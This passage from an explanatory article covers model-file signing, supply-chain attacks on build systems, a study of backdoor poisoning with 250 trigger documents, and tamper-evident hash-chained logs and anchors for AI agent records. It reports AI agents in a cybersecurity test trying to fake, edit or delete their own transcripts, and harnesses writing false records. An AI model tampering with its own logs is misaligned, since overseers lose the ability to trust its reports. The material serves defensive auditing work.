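An OMS signature doesn't prevent a rollback to an older signed version. According to NVIDIA, including the version number in a signature file is optional. Even if it's there, the company has to know which version to expect and reject the others. The simplest way is to store the digest of the chosen version and accept nothing else. A program that updates automatically can record the highest version number it has installed and reject anything lower, but this doesn't help a new user, who has no recorded version yet.

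For new users, the laboratory can sign a short statement that names the current version and expires in, say, a week, and replace it weekly with a newly signed one. The attacker can still replay the latest statement, but only until it expires. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, works this way, and Sigstore uses it to distribute its own certificates. A key used every week is easier to steal than one kept in a safe, so the framework uses a separate key for these statements.

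The company in the running example may want the old version. If the evaluator tested version 1, its results may not hold for version 2. The company can learn from a signed statement about the current version that the laboratory has replaced the tested model, but someone still has to choose between a version with a known defect and an untested replacement.

### How many models are signed

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. One of its examples is a copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but they have to trust NVIDIA that the model came from Meta. That trust is a bigger problem when users don't know the publisher. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who converts a model and adds a backdoor can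 sign the result just as validly as an honest person could.

IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, according to its release announcement. Signing was rare on the site a few years earlier, when *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 percent. These signatures show who made a commit, which is a recorded change in Git. The count predates the OMS format and doesn't include signatures made with Sigstore's library.

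A newer study, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), measured the quantity and quality of signatures on Hugging Face and on three sites for ordinary software (Maven, PyPI and Docker Hub). It also predates OMS, but its findings suggest what would lead more developers to sign. Requiring signatures increased their number, and dedicated tools reduced the number of faulty ones. Developers who had signed once tended to continue. Hugging Face had neither a requirement nor a tool of this kind. It also didn't give outsiders the public keys behind its signed commits, so they had to rely on the site to tell them whether a signature was valid.

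Signing a model often fails to protect it because nobody checks the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that in Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many servers, checking models as they download "remains manual". A Sigstore add-on can automate the check, but only for programs that an administrator has labeled. Organizations also rarely sign the templates and other small files in a release, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026).

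### A compromised build with a valid signature

The measures described so far detect only changes made after the laboratory hashes the files. If someone altered file 17 an hour earlier, the laboratory will hash the altered file, sign its digest and log the signature. The company and the evaluator will both find that the altered file matches the signed digest.

Software developers have tried to close this gap with provenance attestations, signed statements, usually from an automated build system, that name the source code and the process that produced a package. In December 2024, attackers got malicious code into four versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer-vision models, by tampering with the cache where the build system keeps components for reuse. The first malicious versions came out through the project's normal release process and had valid attestations, according to PyPI's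 *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024).

Glenn Jocher, the founder of Ultralytics, said that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Socket reports that William Woodruff of the security firm Trail of Bits replied that nothing had been bypassed. The project's own process had produced the attestations, and PyPI had correctly verified them. The attestations helped investigators by giving the time and the exact source version, which pointed to the cache. The attackers then published a second round of malicious versions using an old password-like token that the project had forgotten to revoke. These versions had no attestations, so a user who required them would have rejected the second round but accepted the first.

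A larger attack followed on May 11, 2026. TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, had an automated job that ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own permissions. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build systems, describes what happened next:

1. The attacker proposed a change that contained malicious code, and the job ran it.
2. The code placed altered components in a cache that the release job also used.
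3. The release job loaded these components, so the attacker's code was now running inside it.
4. The code read the job's login token from memory, used it to get signatures from Sigstore, and published 84 malicious packages.

The attestations listed the right repository, process and build system, and nobody could tell them from genuine ones. The malicious code went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the French AI developer Mistral.

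The security firm StepSecurity said the packages had valid attestations at SLSA's Build Level 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. SLSA disputes this because Level 3 requires that one build can't tamper with another's cache and that no build can reach the signing credentials, and TanStack's build system guaranteed neither. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its objection is reasonable. It also accepts that provenance can't help once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted build, since the attestation will correctly describe a process that didn't do what the developer intended.

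Two other checks could have caught the attack. The release jobs that published the malicious packages failed because one of TanStack's own tests found a problem, but only after the attacker had used the stolen token. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages from failed jobs would have exposed the attack within minutes. Rebuilding the packages on a separate system and comparing the results could also have exposed it, since a clean build would have produced different bytes.

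Rebuilding works for software that compiles in minutes, but retraining a 70-billion-parameter model to check a digest is impractical, and a second training run would normally give different weights anyway. The laboratory can at least hash the weights on the training machines as soon as training ends, then compare those digests with the manifest before signing it. This would reveal a change made during packaging or upload, but not one made during training. The evaluator also tests the altered files, and will expose the change if it affects anything those tests measure.

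### Poisoned before anyone hashed it

An attacker who can add text to the training data doesn't need access to the laboratory. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested how much text such an attack takes. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included a few malicious documents. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a string of random words. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

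With 250 such documents, the attack worked on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably. The attack made the models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and the experiment doesn't show whether so few documents could cause dangerous behaviour or affect much larger models.

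Suppose the laboratory's dataset contains 260 million documents, including these 250 malicious documents, and the laboratory computes the dataset's SHA-256 digest. Every later copy will match that digest even though it is poisoned. Reading a sample is unlikely to reveal the problem, since 1,000 documents picked at random have only about a 0.1 percent chance of including a malicious one.

### What a dataset's hash can rule out

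The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for signed records called Content Credentials, which people use mainly for photos and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the standard to datasets and models. It recommends storing a dataset's hash in its credential and says the hash can verify that the dataset "has not been modified by a data poisoning attack". Red Hat also lists protection against dataset poisoning among the benefits of signing.

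This is true only of changes made after someone computed the hash. The guidance defines poisoning as either altering existing training data or adding malicious data, and an attacker can do either before the dataset has a hash. In the experiment with 250 documents, a credential would have confirmed that all of them were present and intact. C2PA is more careful about models, writing that signatures protect against "post-signature modifications", and its section on datasets should include the same qualification.

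Some real attacks happen after hashing. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) examines large image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. Some of the domains had expired by then, and the researchers calculated that $60 would have bought enough of them to replace 0.01 percent of the images in one dataset. If the list had included a digest of each image, every replacement would have failed the check, but so would many harmless changes, such as a website resizing an image.

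The same researchers described an attack on Wikipedia that a digest cannot detect. Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, and AI developers train on them. An attacker can add false or malicious text to an article just before the copy is made. Editors may remove the text from the live page within minutes, but it stays in the copy, and the digest is computed from the copy with that text included.

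C2PA also suggests giving separate credentials to the training and testing parts of a dataset, and listing a model's training data in the model's own credential. These records can't show that the data was clean. But if a researcher finds the 250 documents two years later, the laboratory can look up the dataset's digest and see which of its models were trained on that dataset.

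## Proving that a chain of records is unaltered

A model file doesn't change after its release, so one digest can cover it for good. But a log gets a new entry with every event, and each new entry makes the previous digest of the whole log out of date. Suppose the company lets its model act as an agent, which can take actions such as paying refunds as well as answer questions, and logs what the agent does. Months later, an auditor wants to know whether anyone has changed the log.

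### Four linked entries

In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. The digest of entry i is

h_i = H(h_(i−1), i, record_i)

The commas stand for an encoding that keeps the three parts separate, and h0 is a fixed starting value, such as 32 zero bytes. One morning's log has four entries:

| i | Record | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14 Customer asks for a $40 refund | h1 = H(h0, 1, record 1) |
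| 2 | 09:15 Agent pays $4,000 | h2 = H(h1, 2, record 2) |
| 3 | 09:16 Agent emails a receipt | h3 = H(h2, 3, record 3) |
| 4 | 09:20 Agent closes the case | h4 = H(h3, 4, record 4) |

The latest digest, h4, is the chain head. An auditor who has h4 can check the whole log by starting from h0, recomputing the four digests and comparing the last one with h4.

Nobody can change a record and keep the same head without finding a collision. To prove this, suppose someone presents a different four-entry log that also ends in h4. The inputs to the final hash are (h3, 4, record 4) in the original and (h3′, 4, record 4′) in the other log. If these inputs differ, they are a collision, because both have the digest h4. If they are equal, record 4 is unchanged and h3′ = h3, so we can make the same comparison for entry 3, then for entries 2 and 1. Since at least one record differs, we must find a collision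 at one of the entries.

The proof also covers logs of other lengths because the inputs include entry numbers. A log with three or five entries has a 3 or a 5 in its final input where the original has a 4, so the final inputs already differ.

The proof relies on collision resistance because the company writes its own records. With MD5, the company could prepare a $4,000 version and a $40 version of record 2 with the same digest, if the record had room for the bytes computed to make the digests match.

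### Rewriting the whole log

The auditor also needs to have received h4 before anyone changed the log. Suppose nobody outside the company kept a copy. An employee changes record 2 to "Agent pays $40" and recomputes three digests:

h2′ = H(h1, 2, record 2′)

h3′ = H(h2′, 3, record 3)

h4′ = H(h3′, 4, record 4)

The employee replaces the old digests with the new ones and gives the log to the auditor, with h4′ as its head. The auditor recomputes the chain and finds every link correct. The employee didn't need to find a collision, because the new log has a new head and the auditor has no earlier head to compare it with. Even with a million later entries, a laptop could recompute the digests in seconds.

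A signature doesn't help if the company holds the signing key, since the employee can sign h4′ as easily as h4. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the integrity of agents' records on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A log that its keeper signs would reach the top level, but the keeper could still rewrite all of it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls and adds each decision to a hash chain. The paper acknowledges more explicitly that a rewrite of the entire database is detectable only if someone has anchored the chain head externally.

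A dishonest keeper can mislead the auditor in at least five ways, and the chain verifies in every case.

| What the keeper does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Rewrites old entries and recomputes the digests | An earlier chain head that someone else kept |
| Cuts off the latest entries | A head that covers them, or the lack of a closing entry |
| Shows different chains to different readers | Readers or witnesses who compare heads |
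| Leaves an event out | Another party's record of the event |
| Writes something false | Another party's record of what happened |

### Keeping the head somewhere else

An anchor is a copy of the chain head held by someone the record keeper doesn't control. If a company emails its auditor the chain head every evening, an employee can still rewrite today's entries undetected until that evening's email, but not yesterday's.

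Inventors used to prove the date of an idea with a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert anything later. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a way to do the same for digital files without having to trust the service that stamps them. A client sends the service a document's digest and gets back a signed certificate. The certificate contains a sequence number, the time, the client's number, the digest, and details of the previous certificate, including a hash of that certificate's links to earlier ones. The service then tells the client whose request came next.

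Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for their certificate, which contains the digest of the disputed document, then ask the client after that, and so on for as long as they like. The service can't insert a backdated document into this sequence without finding a hash collision, because it has already handed out the certificates that follow. According to Haber and Stornetta, the service could then cheat only by preparing a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

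This scheme works only if clients keep their certificates, and a challenger may have to contact many of them. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta replaced the chain with a Merkle tree and proposed printing its root in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. For a million documents, the tree cuts the check from as many as a million steps to 20.

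Bayer and colleagues also showed how to keep old evidence valid when a hash function weakens. Before anyone can break the old function, the owner timestamps the document together with its old certificate, using a stronger function. This corrected the 1991 paper, which had suggested renewing only the certificate. The certificate contains the document's old digest, so once collisions become possible, a second document might match that digest too. A company that anchors a log with SHA-256 today could later renew the evidence by anchoring the full log and its old anchors under a newer function.

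Anchors protect nothing written since the last one. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, worked on machines that are often offline and that an intruder might take over between contacts with a trusted computer. The machine and the trusted computer share a secret starting key, A0. The machine uses key A_j to compute a message authentication code for entry j, then replaces the key with

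A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 5,000 finds only the current key. They can't run the hash function backwards to get the earlier keys, so they can't forge replacements for any of the 5,000 entries. They can delete entries, but the trusted computer will notice when it next sees the log.

Nothing protects entries written after the takeover, because the machine then writes whatever the intruder wants. The method also doesn't protect the auditor from the company. If the company controls the machine from the start, it can save A0 and compute every later key.

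### Cutting off the end

Suppose the company deletes entries 3 and 4 and presents h2 as the chain head. The two remaining entries still form a valid chain, so the auditor could detect the deletion only with a copy of h3 or h4. An anchor of h2 doesn't help, since it matches the shortened log.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured this weakness in *Agent Flight Recorder*. They built a logging system for agents and altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, with different layers of protection switched on. A hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed them at the last event because no later entry contained that event's digest. An attacker who recomputed the later digests, as the employee did above, would have escaped detection at every position.

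A closing entry can reveal that the end of a log has been removed. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine writes a final entry and then erases its key, so an intruder who shortens the log can't write a valid closing entry at an earlier point. An agent that runs continuously never closes its log, so the company could instead agree to send the auditor a new head every hour, and a late one would raise suspicion. Someone has to check for late heads, because an operator can delay its anchors, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out.

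### Different chains for different readers

The company could also give the auditor the chain that ends in h4 and give its insurer the one that ends in h4′. Both chains verify, and if the company sends each reader a head every evening, each chain also matches that reader's anchors. This is a fork, and neither reader can detect it alone. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the hash chain and the Merkle tree detected none of the ten forks, but comparing each chain with a published anchor revealed them all.

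Two readers can easily compare heads for the same entry. But if the auditor's head dates from Monday and the insurer's from Friday, someone has to recompute every entry in between to see whether the later log extends the earlier one. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) greatly reduced this work by storing the log as a growing tree. To prove that a given event is in a log of 80 million, a hash chain might need 800 MB of data, while their prototype needed 3 KB. *Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962; Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) gave public logs of web certificates the same two kinds of proof, that a log contains an entry and that it extends an earlier log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) has since replaced that standard.

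An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. It works like checking one file against a Merkle root. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Let L1 to L4 be the leaf digests of the four log entries, and N1 = H(L1 ‖ L2). Leaving out the bytes that mark leaves and inner nodes, the roots after three and four entries are

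R3 = H(N1 ‖ L3)

R4 = H(N1 ‖ H(L3 ‖ L4))

Suppose the auditor has R3 and the insurer has R4. The company sends them N1, L3 and L4, and they check that these digests produce both roots. If the digests do, the first three entries are the same in both logs, unless someone has found a collision. If the company had changed entry 2 between computing R3 and R4, the two trees would contain different values of N1, and no three digests would produce both roots. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 digests.

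These proofs detect tampering only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach warn that a keeper who knows nobody will check an entry can alter it without being caught. In their design, anyone who adds an entry immediately sends the new root to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

Witnesses can do this checking for everyone else. A witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a valid consistency proof from the old root to the new. Readers then reject any root without enough witness signatures. If they require k signatures from a group of n witnesses, the company can get two conflicting roots accepted only if at least 2k − n witnesses sign both. In a group of five, one dishonest witness may be enough if readers require three signatures, but the company needs at least three dishonest witnesses if readers require four.

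The company could try to choose friendly witnesses. Haber and Stornetta's second scheme, published in 1991, addresses this by using the document's own digest to pick the witnesses at random. If 10 percent of the possible witnesses are dishonest and each document needs 20 witnesses, a forger has to try about 10^20 documents to find one whose witnesses are all dishonest.

### What a blockchain adds

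A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers store and extend under common rules, which makes old entries very hard to change. To use one as an anchor, the company publishes its chain head or root in a transaction.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared blockchain anchoring with signed digests, transparency logs, timestamp services and no anchor. They conclude that only a blockchain lets two organizations settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand on a third party to trust. They argued for this conclusion rather than testing it, and had built only the blockchain version. They concede that a transparency log or a timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties already agree on an auditor, as the company in the example does.

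*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes blockchain anchors for agents' records and describes the limits of what they prove. An anchor shows that a record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since. It doesn't show who wrote the record, whether the record is true, or whether the logging software captured the event accurately. It may not show the order of events either, because network delays and transaction fees affect which anchor appears first.

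The company also has to keep the log itself, since nobody can reconstruct lost entries from a digest. The company could anchor both h4 and h4′ from different accounts, then reveal only the more convenient one, much like the researchers who prepared twelve election predictions. The auditor therefore has to know in advance which account the company will use.

### Entries that were false from the start

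Anchors and witnesses protect entries only after someone has written them. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. According to Brömme, outside investigators found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of their own transcripts. An anchor could have revealed edits made after someone hashed the transcript, but not a false entry already in it.

An agent runs through a harness, a program that passes messages to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. The harness usually writes the agent's log too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. None did, and the harness was the only writer in all 16. Thirteen kept nothing suitable, and the other three kept an append-only log. A language model made these judgments and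 had to quote the relevant code each time. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that passed.

The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness hashed the false records as it wrote them and nobody changed them afterwards.

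Careful reading also failed to detect most alterations. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records from other runs and gave the altered and original copies to three language models. The best model detected 49 percent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. A panel of people detected 37 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent.

The method that worked was a second record, kept by a separate program that the harness couldn't control. The program logged every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Two checks then compared this ledger with the harness's record, one to find items missing from the harness's record and the other to find items missing from the ledger.

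The main test consisted of 84 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 across three harnesses. The researchers fixed the rules for both checks before the first run, then made 66 altered copies of the records.

| Alteration | Copies | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| An invented item | 19 | 19 |
| A changed item | 17 | 16 |
| A missing item | 30 | 29 |
| Total | 66 | 64 |

The check for invented or changed items raised no alarm on the 84 unaltered records. The check for missing items correctly flagged 15 of them, because a harness called SWE-agent had dropped some of the model's requests through a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several together, the harness rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection.

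The checks raised no false alarms on 84 records, but with so few records the true rate could be as high as about 3.5 percent. The rules also needed adjusting to reach this result. In an earlier test, which used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, the checks flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms came from one harmless pattern, and only one alarm remained after the researchers extended the list of exceptions. A company that uses a different harness will probably need to adjust the rules too.

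Dai and colleagues also tried to defeat their own checks. They gave a language model the rules and asked it to add false items that would pass. The checks caught its newly written text in all 65 attempts, but missed all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line change stopped the repeats, but also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from another harness.

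In a harder test, the harness also gave the model false results, changing a failed software test to a passed one before the model saw it. The ledger's copy of the messages then contained the same false result. But the ledger had also recorded the exit code, which a program returns to indicate success or failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

The ledger's operator could still rewrite it. For the 84 runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls to the model, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. If the company operated both the harness and the ledger, an auditor would need such copies from someone outside the company.

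### Why a log can't prove its own completeness

Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this limit applies to every log that a party keeps about itself. Their main example, invented for teaching, is a firm whose agent sends documents by email. The firm says a person approves every external email. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It contains three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, recorded four.

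A seal on a log can't reveal an email that was never logged. Suppose an agent sends emails *a* and *b* with approval and logs both. In a second possible history, it also sends *c* without approval and doesn't log it. The log, its signatures, its hash chain and any copy of its head that an outsider holds are identical in both histories, so an auditor who sees only these must reach the same verdict in both. Either a yes or a no to whether every email had approval would be wrong in one of the histories, so the auditor can only answer that the claim is undecidable from this evidence.

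In their proof, Zhao and colleagues assume, among other things, that the firm may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. The harness in *Hearsay* did invent entries, but this doesn't weaken the result. If the firm can also invent entries, more histories fit the same log, and the auditor knows even less. The assumption does matter for another of Zhao and colleagues' conclusions, that a single unapproved email in the records disproves the firm's claim, because an employee with a grudge could have added that email.

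The argument also assumes that the agent can act without leaving a trace in any record outside the company's control. A company can prevent this. Haber and Stornetta gave the example of a telephone switch that won't connect a call without linking information from the previous one, so every call has to join the chain. Similarly, the company's bank could pay a refund only after receiving proof that the request is in the log. The log of refunds would then be complete, as long as the bank enforces the rule and the agent has no other way to pay.

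Zhao and colleagues also assume that the outside record is accurate and that the firm can't alter it. In the example, the mail gateway is run by the firm's own IT department, which is independent of the team behind the agent. But a director with authority over both could have the fourth email removed from the gateway's log. A record at the recipient's end would be stronger evidence.

Even if the gateway is honest, its record doesn't show whether the agent sent the fourth email, because people also used the account it came from. Zhao and colleagues treat that email as undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

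Finally, the auditor in the proof accepts only certainty, while real auditors often work with samples. The auditor could secretly send the company's agent 100 refund requests and look for all of them in the log. If the company left out a random 5 percent of events, there would be only a 0.6 percent chance that all 100 appeared. But a company that left out only embarrassing events would pass, unless the test requests caused such an event. Sampling is therefore good at detecting omissions by faulty software like SWE-agent and poor at detecting deliberate concealment. It is also consistent with the proof, because the auditor's list of test requests is a record that the company didn't write.

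### The cost of a record without completeness

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed Agent Flight Recorder to protect the content and order of events, let outsiders check them, and keep private details encrypted. They list completeness as a non-goal because the recorder can't log an action that never reaches it. Their claim that outsiders can verify a record with "no trust in the operator" is therefore true only of events that the operator passed to the recorder.

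Within those limits, the system is cheap:

| Per event | Plain logging | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Storage | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The system groups events into batches of 100 and anchors one root per batch. Preparing the anchor takes about 30 milliseconds, which a real deployment could do in the background. At the assumed prices, anchoring 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, an intruder could rewrite at most about 100 seconds of events before the next anchor.

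Most of these measurements come from simulated agents. The researchers also replayed 38 events from real coding tasks, which took less time per event because they contained less data. The recorder fills gaps in its Merkle tree by copying the last leaf, much as Bitcoin does. A verifier should therefore check the sequence numbers to confirm that nobody has repeated the final event.

Checking each action before it happens takes longer than recording it. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action for a system that does both, while a model often takes seconds to answer, so speed is a weak reason for leaving out either protection. A second, independent record takes up space. In one set of runs, the ledger in *Hearsay* was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, mainly because it kept every version of files that two harnesses rewrote at each step.

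### What Article 12 requires

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. According to Zhao and colleagues, a July 2026 amendment set this duty to begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and on August 2, 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

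Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. Zhao and colleagues add that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A provider could therefore meet the recording requirement with a log that its own staff can edit. An auditor who needs stronger evidence would have to ask for anchors and a second record by contract.

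Article 12 may not apply to the company's refund agent, because the duty depends on what a system is for. It probably would apply if the company used the same model to decide who gets a loan.

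## Checking copies that were legitimately converted

Many companies never run the exact files that a laboratory released. At two bytes each, the laboratory's 70 billion weights take 140 GB, more than most computers can hold in memory. Suppose the company instead downloads a 40 GB copy that a volunteer made by storing most weights in about four bits each. The copy's digest won't be in the laboratory's signed manifest, however careful and honest the volunteer was.

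The mismatch proves that the copy differs from the original, but so does every honestly converted copy, so the mismatch is not evidence of tampering. The laboratory's signature doesn't help, because it covers only the original's bytes. The volunteer could sign the copy, but that would show only who made it.

### Three kinds of conversion

The simplest conversion changes only the file format. Developers usually publish weights as safetensors files, while llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, reads GGUF. Converting from one format to the other creates a new header and often reorders the weights, so the digest changes even though every weight keeps its value.

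Other conversions change how the file represents numbers. Bfloat16 and float16 both use two bytes per number but divide the bits differently, so the number 1 is stored as 3F80 in bfloat16 and 3C00 in float16. Float16 can't represent some of the very small numbers that bfloat16 can, so a few weights may change slightly or become zero.

Quantization changes nearly every weight. The quantization program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to a whole multiple of that scale. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.11, −0.32, 0.26 and 0.70 become the codes 1, −3, 3 and 7. The file stores each code in four bits and the scale once per block. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each code by the scale and gets 0.1, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. Nobody can recover the original weights from these numbers. A slightly different scale can also change the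 codes. With a scale of 0.105, the third code would be 2 instead of 3.

### Repeating the conversion

The company can still check the volunteer's copy by re-derivation, which means repeating the conversion on the laboratory's original and comparing the result with the copy. If the bytes match, the volunteer made no changes other than the conversion.

The method comes from ordinary software, where developers publish source code but users run a program that someone else compiled from it. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets the same bytes, so independent volunteers can check the published program. Liu and Tsai report that over 96 percent of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system pass this test, even when testers deliberately vary the build conditions. Many of the differences between builds came from details such as timestamps and folder names,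 which developers could standardize. Where that doesn't work, they record the build conditions so that others can recreate them.

To repeat a quantization, the company needs:

- the original weights
- the recipe, which gives the precision for each part of the model
- the calibration file, if the volunteer used one, with statistics about which weights matter most
- the tokenizer, chat template and other contents of the file
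- the environment, meaning the version of the quantizing program, the compiler that built it, the compiler's settings and the type of processor

If one of these differs, an honest rebuild may produce different bytes, and the company can't tell whether the volunteer used other settings or tampered with the model.

### None of 198 repositories recorded enough

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each repository and downloaded only its first 8 to 16 MB, because the header is at the start. They also searched every model card, the page where a publisher describes the model.

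| What they looked for | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Original weights, and the calibration file if there was one | 148 |
| Version of the quantizing program, stated on the card | 19 |
| Compiler, processor type or rounding setting of the build | 0 |
| Everything needed to repeat the conversion | 0 |

The figure of 148 is generous because it includes repositories whose named base model has public weights. If someone trained the model further, those weights are its parent's. Only 111 repositories supplied full-precision weights themselves, along with any calibration file.

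The count was zero partly because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no header could have passed. Liu and Tsai acknowledge this, and they also searched the model cards to see whether publishers described the build environment there. Sixty cards mentioned particular hardware, but only in explaining how to run the model.

The missing record also matters more for some files than for others. Of the 198 files, 154 used types of quantization whose output probably depends on the environment. Another 23 used simpler types, at least one of which produced the same output on different computers in a later test.

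A verifier can also try likely conversion settings to see whether any reproduces the file exactly. A match shows that an honest conversion of the original produces those bytes, so the verifier doesn't need a record to confirm the guess. If every guess fails, the verifier has learned little.

### Two settings that reproduced seven of eight files

Liu and Tsai tried re-derivation on eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four Qwen model repositories. All four repositories came from one publisher, who discloses more than most. The model cards named the version of llama.cpp, and the publisher supplied the full-precision weights and the calibration files. Using only these materials and llama.cpp's standard recipes, they produced an identical copy of one of the eight files.

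The first missing setting was the recipe. A label such as Q4_K_M refers to a standard mixture of precisions, but the publisher had stored some parts of three of the models at higher precision than the standard recipe does. Liu and Tsai copied the recipe from the header of the finished file, which lists the precision of every part. The other missing setting was floating-point contraction, a compiler setting that affects rounding.

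A model's weights are divided into tables called tensors, and the smallest of these models has 335. On a computer with an ARM processor, the number of tensors in its 4-bit file that matched exactly was:

| | Contraction on (the default) | Contraction off |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 140 | 260 |
| Publisher's recipe | 193 | 335 |

Neither correction was enough by itself. On x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make, the default build already left contraction off, so only the recipe was missing. With both settings right, seven of the eight files were identical on x86 and five on ARM.

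Two of the three ARM failures were harmless. In each file, one tensor contained all-zero blocks, which the two kinds of processor encoded differently. Both encodings represent zero, so the files' bytes differed but every weight had the same value.

The file that failed on both processors was the 4-bit version of a 7-billion-parameter model. The publisher made it with an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor of the computer that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and the best reproduced 170 of 339 tensors. The publisher probably used a configuration they didn't try, but re-derivation can't rule out tampering with this file.

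The results held for a few other files. Liu and Tsai could not exactly reproduce any of the publisher's 23 quantized versions of the smallest Qwen model from the label alone, but they reproduced all 23 with the recipe. For a model from IBM's Granite family that the same publisher had converted, the recipe raised the number of matching tensors in the 4-bit file from 263 of 363 to all of them. These results are encouraging for recent files, but they all come from one unusually open publisher, so they don't show how many of the other repositories would pass.

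If the volunteer had deliberately stored an important part of the model at very low precision, the header of the file under test would list that precision, and a rebuild that copied its recipe from there would reproduce it. The company should therefore compare the recipe with the standard one and ask about any surprising differences.

Liu and Tsai also had to compare the digest of each tensor instead of the digest of the whole file, because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's path on the user's computer into the header. The tensor digests don't cover the chat template, which is also in the header, so the company must check the template separately.

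### Why the calibration file has to come from the publisher

To make a calibration file, the publisher runs the model on sample text and records which weights most influence the output. The quantizer then prioritizes preserving those weights. The smallest Qwen model's card linked to the sample text, so Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the file using the same text and the same version of the program.

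The new calibration file had the right structure, but the values in all 186 of its entries differed from the published ones, typically by about 0.006 percent. Turning contraction off made no difference. When the model was quantized with the new file, 141 of the 335 tensors no longer matched the published copy. The publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and its digest, since even someone with the same text may be unable to recreate it.

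The earlier step, changing the file format, caused less trouble. Liu and Tsai tested it on one model. They converted the developer's safetensors files to 16-bit GGUF and got exactly the file that the publisher had released, so for that model they could check the first conversion against the developer's weights.

### How rounding changes a file

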